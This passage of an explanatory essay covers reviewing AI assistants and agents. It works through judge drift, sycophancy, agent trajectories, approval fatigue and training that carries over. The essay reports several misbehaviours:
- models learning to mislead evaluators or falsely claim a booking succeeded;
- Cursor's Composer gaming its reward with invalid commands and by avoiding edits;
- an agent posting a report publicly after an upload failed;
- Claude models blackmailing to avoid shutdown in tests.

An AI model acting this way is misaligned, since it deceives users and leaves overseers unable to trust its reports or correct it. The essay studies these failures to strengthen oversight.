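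Those were early-2026 models reading long chat histories, so the exact figure is probably out of date. The problem still matters for companies because searching for contradictions won't find a conflict that depends on background knowledge. *PACMI* (2026) proposes tracing how memories depend on one another, so that when one becomes invalid, the system can find later claims and decisions that relied on it. The shop could do something similar by hand, listing the courier contract as a source for every entry about labels.

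When two entries openly disagree, software can flag them before the assistant answers. *ConflictRAG* (2026) does this with 90.8% accuracy, using a small classifier and consulting an LLM only on selected cases. Its example is a search for the recommended dose of vitamin D that returns 400 units from a 2010 guideline and 600 to 800 from a 2020 one. The newer guideline should take precedence there, but the newest entry isn't always the right one. A 45-day limit for marketplace orders and a 60-day limit for the shop's own website can both be valid. An employee's casual message may also be more recent than the official policy without replacing it. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built around such conflicts between chats, emails, reports and slides, found that AI agents struggle with them. The shop therefore needs a rule about which source has authority, and the best time to check for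 conflicts is when someone proposes a new entry.

### Has the system changed, or the judge?

As outdated reviewer corrections accumulate, a company may hope to detect the problem through falling scores from its LLM judge. But the judge is usually a model run by another company, and an update can suddenly make it stricter or more lenient. The company therefore has to find out whether its assistant or its judge has changed before deciding what to fix.

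*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes changes in the judge from changes in the assistant by using "anchors", a fixed set of outputs that people have already graded. The current judge regrades some of them at regular intervals. Changes in the assistant can't affect these outputs, so if the judge's scores move away from the human grades, the judge must have changed.

Scores vary from one anchor to the next, so the method also needs a way to tell a real change from noise. Li treats it as a bet. For each criterion in the rubric, the monitor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each regraded anchor by

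1 + λ × (usual gap − current gap)

The gap is the judge's score minus the human grade, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier results. This stake grows if the judge becomes stricter, and a second stake, with the sign reversed, grows if the judge becomes more lenient.

If the judge hasn't changed, the average multiplier is 1, and the chance that a stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. Five criteria and two directions give ten stakes, so the risk of a false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring continues. If the judge becomes stricter by 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, the rescaled gap falls by 0.05. With λ = 1 and no noise, the stake grows by 5% per anchor and passes 100 after 95 anchors.

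A similar monitor tracks the judge's scores on live outputs. If only that monitor raises an alarm, the change is attributed to the system. If the anchor monitor raises an alarm first, or within a set number of outputs afterwards, the change is attributed to the judge.

Li tested this by replaying two public datasets, one of AI assistant replies and one of summaries. Each run had 1,200 outputs, with a change after the first 300. The judge regraded one of 200 anchors after every five outputs.

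| What changed | Expected verdict | Correct runs, replies | Correct runs, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No alarm | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| The system got worse | System | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| A newer, more lenient model became the judge | Judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| The judge received a stricter prompt | Judge | 57 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt and worse system together | Judge | 53 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

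The stricter prompt is the hardest test because it lowers the scores of live outputs, which makes a healthy system look worse. The more lenient judge could not have had this effect, since the live monitor reacts only to falling scores. In the last row, "judge" counts as correct even though the system had also gotten worse. A company that gets this verdict still has to recalibrate the judge and then check the assistant.

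The method needs enough anchors to distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the system. Li tested it with an artificial change in the judge, using 50 anchors and regrading one after every 20 outputs. The method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs on the replies, compared with none when it used the full set. After the stricter prompt, it took a median of 370 further outputs for the anchors to raise an alarm on the replies and 205 on the summaries.

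Li also tried what the paper calls the industry default, rerunning an ordinary significance test on recent scores each time a new one arrives. This raised false alarms in 75% of the runs on replies in which nothing had changed. A test with a 5% error rate will eventually raise a false alarm by chance if repeated often enough.

The two judge changes were real, but Li simulated the declines in the system and replayed old data. The experiment shows that a silent update can change a judge's scores and that anchors can reveal the change, but not how often this happens to companies. Scores will also fall if customers start asking harder questions, so a "system" verdict doesn't necessarily mean the system got worse.

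Anchors become outdated when a company's standards change. Suppose the shop extends its usual limit from 30 days to 45. If it updates the judge's rubric but not the anchors, the judge's grades will differ from the old human grades, and the monitor will flag the judge's correct grades as errors. If the shop updates neither, the judge will still match the anchors but will pass refusals that are wrong under the new limit. The anchors, like the shop's other graded examples, need new labels whenever the policy changes, and Li also recommends relabeling them periodically.

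The anchors have to cover the kinds of cases the judge will grade. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that a reasonable-looking edit to a rubric can shift a judge's verdicts in one domain without changing its agreement with people on a benchmark. If nearly all the shop's anchors concern ordinary returns, they may not reveal that new wording has changed how the judge treats warranty claims.

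### Learning to look right

Training an assistant to win approval creates a different kind of problem. Suppose the shop compares two versions on 1,000 drafts each. The first makes 100 obvious errors, and the employee catches 80. The second makes 120 errors that are hard to see, and she catches 24.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with errors | 100 | 120 |
| Errors she catches | 80 | 24 |
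| Drafts she accepts | 920 | 976 |
| Errors that reach customers | 20 | 96 |

If the shop keeps the version with the higher acceptance rate, it will choose the one that sends customers nearly five times as many errors. Training on acceptance repeats this kind of selection many times in small steps. The model doesn't need to intend to deceive, because drafts whose errors are hard to see earn more reward than drafts whose errors are obvious.

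*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains that a reward model can learn to associate high ratings with answers that mirror a user's opinions, and so reward agreement. Further training then produces more agreement, even where the user is wrong, a tendency called sycophancy.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the combined effect of this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the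 company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the experts' impressions against the good results, and it chose to release the model. It later called this the wrong decision and committed to blocking releases on the basis of such impressions even when user tests look good.

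This was an early assessment of an update that combined several changes, so it's unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings. The ratings also came from ordinary users judging answers to their own questions, while the shop's employee reviews drafts addressed to someone else and has less reason to be flattered by them. But if the shop trained on its customers' satisfaction ratings, the assistant could learn to promise refunds that the policy doesn't allow.

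Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported that models could learn to convince evaluators of wrong answers (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. The training raised people's approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. In one version of the question-answering task, people accepted 65% of the wrong answers, up from 41% before the training.

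This result now looks doubtful. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit, may explain a large part of the findings. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. In the LessWrong version of their critique, they say they don't dispute the general point that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

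Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. The users couldn't see the failure and tended to rate the model badly if it admitted one. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of travelling.

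In another task, the model played a therapist. Only 2% of the simulated users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behavior, but it learned to recognize them from their background. It gave the others appropriate advice, so an average over all users would hardly have changed. The researchers also used LLM judges to remove bad conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

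The researchers designed the simulated ratings to be exploitable, so these results show what training can produce when such feedback exists, not how common such feedback is. Still, the booking task is worryingly similar to ordinary office work. If a draft tells a customer "I've issued your refund" and the employee reviewing it can't see the payment record, she can't tell whether that's true. The 2% result suggests another risk if an assistant can tell who will review a draft, because it could learn to be less honest in drafts for the most lenient reviewer.

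Live use of a coding product has since provided clearer evidence. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer model on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. In a live comparison, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Later, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

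Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because people who need working code will complain. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it produces a better model. This argument is reasonable for failures that users notice, such as an assistant that keeps asking questions. User complaints give less protection against code that works today but contains a security flaw, since users will keep it and the model will receive a good score.

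Other live training has produced similar evidence. According to *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), Han and colleagues trained a model in 2025 to win positive reactions from real users, and saw both a measurable gain and pressure towards reward hacking. The 2026 paper proposes predicting several specific user behaviors over different periods instead of a single reaction, which makes it easier to see what a model is exploiting.

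Optimising for approval has caused trouble in commercial products that learned from their users' reactions. There is much less evidence from companies that train on feedback from designated domain reviewers. The closest evidence is from Airbnb's pilot, where training on preferences alone made replies seem more helpful but weakened their citations.

A company can reduce the risk by not training on the results of some of its checks. When a colleague rechecks a random sample of approved replies, the shop could have her compare them with the order history, the payment record and the current policy. If reviewers accept a larger share of replies while accuracy on this sample stays flat, the assistant is probably getting better at looking right. Cursor's experience suggests that the shop should also count how often the assistant asks a question or passes a case to a person, because a model can avoid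 criticism by leaving difficult work to someone else.

The sample has to stay separate from training. If the shop starts rewarding the assistant for its score on those checks, the assistant will gradually learn to exploit them too. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, treats this as a problem common to benchmarks, reward models and safety tests, since any of these scores can improve without an improvement in the quality it stands for.

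### Reviewers who learn from the drafts

A reviewer's own standard can also shift as she gets used to what the drafts leave out, such as who pays for return postage. A new employee who has only edited AI drafts may assume they are complete and never add the missing sentence. The assistant then learns from her replies, and the next new employee learns from its drafts, until the omission looks like the shop's normal practice.

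The assistant's drafts can also become evidence for its later answers. Many companies let their assistants search old support tickets. If those tickets contain replies that the assistant wrote and an employee approved, the assistant may find its own earlier mistake and cite it as a precedent. Five tickets with the same wrong limit might look like five independent confirmations, even though they all came from one bad draft.

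This kind of self-reference is an inference, and none of the studies discussed here has tracked it through a company's feedback loop. The nearest evidence is the study where dietitians added criteria that copied features of the AI answers they had just read. It covered a single session and can't show whether the effect lasts or whether reviewers pass it on to the model. Some convergence would also be welcome, such as new employees learning clearer wording from the drafts.

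The shop could test for harmful convergence by having employees answer a small random sample of cases before they see a draft. If these replies mention postage less often over the years while customers keep asking about it, the drafts are a likely cause. The shop would get stronger evidence by randomly assigning new employees either to start with AI drafts or to write their own replies for the first few months, then comparing the two groups.

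Replies written without an AI draft also give the shop examples that the assistant hasn't influenced. The shop should label these replies and record which of its other stored replies began as AI drafts. Otherwise, nobody will be able to tell the two apart a few years later, when the shop wants to know what its experienced staff used to tell customers.

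## Can reviewers judge the work of more autonomous agents?

So far the shop's employee has mostly judged drafts. Suppose the shop now lets its assistant handle returns from start to finish. When the customer with the headphones writes in, the agent finds the order, checks the returns policy, creates a postage label, pays the refund, updates the stock records and sends an email. The employee now has to judge both the trajectory, which is the full record of an agent's steps on one task, and the effects of those steps in the shop's payment and stock systems.

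### Why a trajectory is harder to review than a draft

Reviewers have much more to read when an agent is more autonomous. A refund reply is a paragraph or two, while the record of an agent handling one return includes each search, each page it opened and each response from another system.

A mistake may also show up long after the step that caused it. Suppose the customer has bought two pairs of headphones and the agent opens the wrong order at its second step. Every later step follows correctly from that order, so the agent refunds the wrong amount and sends a clear, polite email confirming it. If the employee notices the error and corrects only the email, the agent may well open the wrong order again next time. To find the cause, she has to work backwards through steps that all look reasonable.

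Some effects are permanent, too. She could have deleted a bad draft, but the shop can't unsend an email, and if it refunds too much, it has to ask the customer for the money back.

Small error rates also add up. If a run has 20 steps, each step is acceptable 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that the whole run is acceptable is

0.99²⁰ = 0.818

If each step an agent takes has an independent 99% chance of being acceptable, about 18% of 20-step runs would contain at least one bad step. Only 37% of 100-step runs would be fully acceptable. For 99% of 20-step runs to be fully acceptable, each step would have to be acceptable about 99.95% of the time.

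Errors in real runs usually aren't independent, since one wrong order number spoils several later steps. For the same error rate per step, this clustering leaves more runs clean. If all the bad steps fell in the same runs, 99% of runs would be clean and the other 1% would be wrong at every step. If no run had more than one bad step, 80% would be clean. The 82% figure is therefore near the low end of this range. Agents also sometimes notice and repair their own mistakes. Still, an error rate that sounds negligible for a single step can leave the employee with one bad run in every five or six.

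### How long the delegated tasks can be

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The tasks are largely software work.

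The trend is more certain than the exact numbers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis to account for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that applied to the 27-hour figure, the true value could be from about 12 to 62 hours.

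When a manager delegates a 27-hour task that is at the limit of a model's time horizon, the model is as likely to get it wrong as right, and the result is more than three working days' worth of work to review. METR can check the answers to the tasks it sets, but a company may not be able to check the work it delegates.

A horizon describes what models can do, but people may delegate much less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. Half of its turns lasted less than about 45 seconds before the agent finished or asked something, or the user stopped it. In early January, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. These are running times, which can't be compared directly with human working time, and they predate the models with the longest horizons.

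### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an agent's finished work is wrong. The 36 participants, most of them intermediate Python programmers, each used a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two of the tasks. In two others, its code contained a silent defect, an error that causes no visible failure and passes the available checks. In the remaining two, the automatic checks failed and a comment pointed out the fault.

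Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could submit the code only after it passed the checks. The researchers had told them that the checks covered basic functionality and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. They readily identified the visible failures, but there is no comparable rate for those, because the failed check announced the fault and nobody could finish without getting past it. The paper also gives no separate confidence ratings for the correct or the visibly failing code. On the silent defects, confidence from 1 to 5 was nearly the same whether participants had fixed the code or not:

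| | Defects fixed | Confidence when fixed | Confidence when missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three tasks | 10 of 36 (28%) | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Last three tasks | 18 of 35 (51%) | 4.22 | 3.94 |

Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place. If the shop asked its employee how sure she was about each run, her answers probably wouldn't help it much in choosing which runs to recheck.

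In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but much of it could not have revealed the fault. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up each member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again showed nothing wrong. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed the fault, because the balance would not have been zero.

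In 23 tasks the extra checking was generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. In 40 tasks participants examined a risk connected to the requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. Five times they had the evidence on the screen but didn't see what it meant, and four times they recognized the defect but failed to fix it. The most common failure came earlier, when participants produced no evidence that could have exposed the defect. This happened in about half of all the tasks.

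Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 on the ones they missed. Some of that difference must be time spent repairing code. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when working on the defects they fixed (62% against 43%), presumably because they were reading and thinking. A company that measured its reviewers' diligence by clicks and keystrokes could easily rate the more careful reviewers as less diligent.

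Knowledge of the subject helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results modestly support asking people who know the work to review it.

Visible failures prompted scrutiny because a failed check gives a reviewer a reason to look, and in this experiment it also came with a description of the fault. Reviewers lose that reason when checks pass, and one participant explained that when both sets of tests passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." In interviews before the experiment, another person recalled an AI citing an article that didn't exist and said the discovery "snapped me out of it".

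Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that this alertness fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. However, they had fixed close to 40% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure, so fading alertness should have brought the rate back to around 40%, not 9%. Perhaps a correct result after a failure is especially reassuring, but chance seems at least as likely an explanation, because the 11 tasks came from only six people and the researchers call the result suggestive.

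The improvement between the first three tasks and the last three may be more useful to a company. Between the two rounds, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. Afterwards they checked about as often as before, but more often chose the right checks. One participant said the results had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice may explain some of the gain, and the shop's employee doesn't normally expect traps in her work. Still, telling reviewers about specific errors they missed seems worthwhile.

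The 39% average depends on which defects were planted. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in a task about overlapping time slots. The tasks were also much smaller than the work people now give to agents, so 39% shouldn't be taken as a general detection rate.

### Less approving, more interrupting

People supervise agents differently after months of use. When Anthropic collected its data, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could switch this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

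Anthropic argues that experienced users have changed how they supervise the agent. If they had simply stopped caring, they would probably interrupt it less. A user who reviews each command before it runs can refuse a bad one and rarely needs to interrupt, while a user who lets the agent run has to watch and step in.

I find this plausible, with some reservations. Part of the rise almost certainly comes from how interruptions are counted, because an objection during an auto-approved run counts as one and a refusal at a permission prompt doesn't. Not every interruption is oversight. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, but in 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more steering, and people who disliked the product had probably stopped using it long before 750 sessions.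 The figures show that many experienced users still step in, but not whether watching catches as many errors as approving did.

Human review of individual actions may be a weak check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of single permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents. This difference could arise even if people read every request, since most commands are harmless and a user can reject a good plan because she prefers another. To test whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

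The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for this loss of attention. The drop is more direct evidence of habituation than the rising approval rates in open-source code review, because every planted command should have been refused. But each tester saw only one such command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who had clicked through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start.

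The company was promoting a replacement, a classifier that checks each action automatically, and reports that it blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no code of their own at stake, so real users might do better than 13.6%. The classifier looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, so it would probably stop the shop's agent from deleting the order database. But a refund on the wrong order looks just like a refund on the right one, and catching the error requires knowing which headphones the customer sent back.

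### How companies check agents

Many companies keep their agents' runs short. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed developers of agents in live use or pilots and interviewed 20 teams. Of the 60 agents with an answer to the question, 68% took at most 10 steps before a person intervened. By the arithmetic above, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish 10 steps without an error about 90% of the time, and a person can stop an error before it spreads further.

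Among 31 respondents who described how they evaluate their agents, 74% had people check the outputs, and 52% used an LLM judge, often alongside human review. In the interviews, every team with a judge also had human reviewers. Some teams sent cases to an expert when the judge's confidence was low and rechecked a random share of the rest.

Other teams limited the damage an agent could do. One agent that investigates faults in live software can only read from the system and write reports for engineers. Other agents make their changes in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where automatic rules test the result before it reaches the real one.

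Many respondents came from the researchers' professional networks. The study ended in November 2025, and agents can now handle much longer tasks, so the step counts are probably out of date.

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two more recent surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat on whether organisations with autonomous agents let them change live systems after automated tests, without human review. In July, 75% of respondents already allowed this for some changes or were preparing to within a year. In August, the combined figure was 56%, with 32% already allowing it for specific low-risk agents or changes and 24% working towards it. The share who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

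A change that large in one month is hard to trust. The two surveys drew on separate, self-selected groups of readers and panel members, and the August group included more people with the final say over AI purchases. Yet the share also fell among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, so the difference in respondents doesn't fully explain the drop. The safer reading is that companies are divided and that many still want a person to approve changes. They have some reason to, since 61% of August respondents whose organisations test before release had seen at least one agent or LLM feature pass internal tests and then fail in front of customers during the previous year.

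### What to review instead of every step

The shop's employee can't read every step of every return, and the permission tests suggest that asking her to approve each step would achieve little. So the shop has to decide where her attention is most useful.

The shop could ask its reviewer to review the agent's plan. A plan is short, she sees it before the agent acts, and Claude Code's users evidently push back on plans. But a plan can't cover what the agent will do when something goes wrong. Anthropic describes a case in its own offices where an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. A reviewer would have had no reason to reject the plan to upload it to the drive. In the shop, the plan "find the order, check the policy, pay the refund" would look right even if the agent then opened the wrong order.

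Reviewing outcomes would catch that mistake, because the employee can compare the refund with the returned item and the payment record without knowing which step failed. This works best when there is a definite right answer and it is available soon. In one case Pan and colleagues studied, an agent helped obtain insurers' approval for medical care, and its developers learned about errors only later, through financial losses or delays for patients. Reviewing outcomes can also miss a policy violation when the outcome is correct, as with the agent that opened confidential forecasts.

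Irreversible actions need a check beforehand, because outcome review comes too late for them. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its developer interface were irreversible, but nearly half of all the actions were software engineering. The company's own example of an irreversible action is emailing a customer, which the shop's agent does on every return, so the employee would have to approve at least one action per return. The shop could instead hold each email and refund for an hour, or let the agent pay small refunds and send larger ones to her. Either would leave her far fewer decisions than approving every step.

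Exception review means that she looks only at runs that software has flagged. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 returns, 180 of them contain a bad step, and an LLM judge flags 150 runs:

| | Runs | Runs with a bad step |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 850 | 72 |
| Total | 1,000 | 180 |

Most of the runs she reads deserve her attention, which should also help keep her alert. But 72 bad runs, 8.5% of the unflagged ones, go through. She would also need to check a random sample of the unflagged runs, as with approved drafts. In a sample of 100, she would find eight or nine bad runs on average and could see what the judge had been missing.

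All of these methods depend on someone at the shop understanding the process well enough to recognize a bad result. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a direct test of such understanding for laboratories that build frontier AI models. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, however much of it AI produced, and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI help, much like a thesis defense. Together, they must understand the design, how the implementation behaves and the process behind it in depth, and be familiar with the main findings. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does beyond what the field understands.

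If they fail an audit, work on that piece stops, along with any release that depends on it, until they can show they understand it. Repeated failures suspend the team's authority to release anything. Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to make people pay more attention, citing a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias.

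At the shop, a colleague from another department could ask the returns manager what the agent does when a customer has two matching orders, who can raise its refund limit, and how anyone would notice if it applied last year's December rule. This would take about an hour. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* similarly needed to know which requirement the code might break and what evidence would reveal the problem.

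Nobody has yet shown that comprehension audits reduce errors. A manager might explain the process well and still skim the runs, and a team that expects an audit could rehearse its answers. The rule that work stops after a failure is also harder to accept for a company with customers waiting for refunds than for a laboratory that can postpone an experiment. A shop could first try the idea when it can wait, such as before raising the agent's refund limit or letting the agent handle a new kind of claim.

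## Do corrections carry over to situations nobody reviewed?

An agent with a higher refund limit or a new kind of claim to handle will face situations that no employee has reviewed. It will have only employees' corrections to earlier work, and how much those help depends on what has changed.

### Four kinds of carry-over

Take the correction that December orders have a 60-day limit.

| Kind of carry-over | Example | What has to carry over |
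|---|---|---|
| To a reworded question | A customer asks whether it's too late to return something from before Christmas | The fact |
| To a new case under the same policy | A customer wants to swap December headphones for another color after 40 days | What the rule covers |
| To a new task | The agent starts handling warranty claims | The habit of checking for exceptions before refusing |
| To conduct with new powers | The agent can now pay refunds without asking | Judgment about when to act and when to ask |

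The evidence that corrections carry over is strongest for reworded questions. Hazoom and colleagues' system found the right entry for 93.7% of LLM-written rewordings, compared with 77.3% of real past questions. A company that tests only with generated rewordings will therefore probably overestimate even this simplest kind of carry-over.

The best evidence that corrections carry over to new cases under the same policy comes from Databricks' test. Stored comments improved answers to new questions, although the test's design made this easier.

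Evidence on new tasks comes mostly from model training. *ToolHazard* (2026) trained two small Qwen models to finish their tasks while resisting attempts to hijack them. The models improved in environments with very different tools and data, and on AgentDojo, an independent benchmark. They couldn't succeed by refusing everything, because an agent that did nothing failed the task. But the training used simulated environments instead of reviewers' corrections. Hazoom and colleagues' test on support tickets used feedback on the ticket assistant's own work, so it doesn't show that correcting one assistant helps another.

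Corrections seem least likely to carry over when a model gains new powers. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared models with and without tools and found that they committed many more violations when they had tools, even on prompts they had always refused as chatbots. Sometimes a model wrote a refusal and made the prohibited tool call anyway. The shop's agent could likewise email a customer that it can't refund a late return while paying the refund, and an employee who read only the email would approve it.

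*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes carry-over to new situations from carry-over to new scaffolds, meaning the software around a model that gives it tools. If the shop changed the scaffold while customers kept asking the same questions, its old test questions would still match what customers ask, but a wrong answer would have different consequences.

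A good score on rewordings is therefore weak evidence of how well the agent will handle new powers. Suppose the shop tests 495 rewordings and five cases in which the agent can pay refunds itself, and the agent gets all 500 right. Its error rate on rewordings is probably below 0.6%. Its error rate on the refund cases could be as high as 45%, because an agent with that error rate would get five in a row right about 5% of the time (0.55⁵).

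### Teaching a model the reasons

In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes chose to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. At the time, nearly all of their safety training consisted of conversations without tools. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that this training had been good enough for chat but fell short when the model worked as an agent.

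They tried to close the gap by training Claude Sonnet 4 further on different sets of examples. They then measured how often it took the harmful option in three fictional tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Additional training | Tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
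| Similar dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The first set had surprisingly little effect, even though every example showed the model turning down an opportunity much like those in the tests. To produce the second set, the researchers told the model to think about its values while it wrote the examples, then removed that instruction before training. These examples showed the same good behavior but explained it better, and harmful choices fell to 3%. The researchers found a similar pattern when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 examples in every set.

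In the advice examples, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and the model helped the user think through the choice. The model never faced the dilemma itself or used a tool. The advice examples still matched the results of the larger set of test-like dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth as much text.

Training on advice also carried over better to a separate automated audit of behavior, where the model trained this way did best overall. Training on test-like dilemmas brought no substantial improvement there. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Those two models differed in many other ways, so the audit is better evidence.

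The larger set of test-like dilemmas apparently contained ethical reasoning too, but it still did worse on the audit, so reasons alone don't explain the advice's success. The range of situations probably mattered as well.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In another experiment, they added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations. The model improved faster on the agent tests, even though the tools were of no use for the requests in those conversations.

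### Other evidence on how far training carries

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* had reported much less carry-over in March 2026. It compared three versions of a model about the size of OpenAI's older o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, one on the same number about AIs that choose badly, and one on neither. All three were then trained in mathematics, coding and reasoning. The versions ranked as expected on questions close to the documents, but they were indistinguishable on average across the tests of agents.

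These documents also explained why the AI had avoided the alternative, so stating reasons doesn't guarantee carry-over. One exception was a blackmail test, where the version trained on good examples behaved better than the one trained on bad examples. That fits Anthropic's result and suggests that blackmail tests may be unusually easy to influence. Both companies' results could be right, because OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect, whereas Anthropic found that its documents worked well alongside other safety training.

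Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The December 2026 post sets out research priorities for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, so this informed judgment is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. It is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, where the most obvious training barely carried over and the researchers had to try many datasets to find one that did.

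Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reported more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But public benchmarks already measured all ten problems, whereas a company that gives its agent a new power may not know which problem to measure.

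In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), 84% of the gains from safety training survived later training for helpfulness. This result is reassuring for a company that retrains often, but it doesn't show that the gains extend to situations the safety training didn't cover.

### Should reviewers record their reasons?

These experiments suggest that the shop should store the employee's reason along with her fix. "Change 30 days to 60" corrects one reply, but a reason such as "We give December orders 60 days because many are gifts that people open weeks later" also helps an agent respond when a customer asks to exchange a present or wants store credit.

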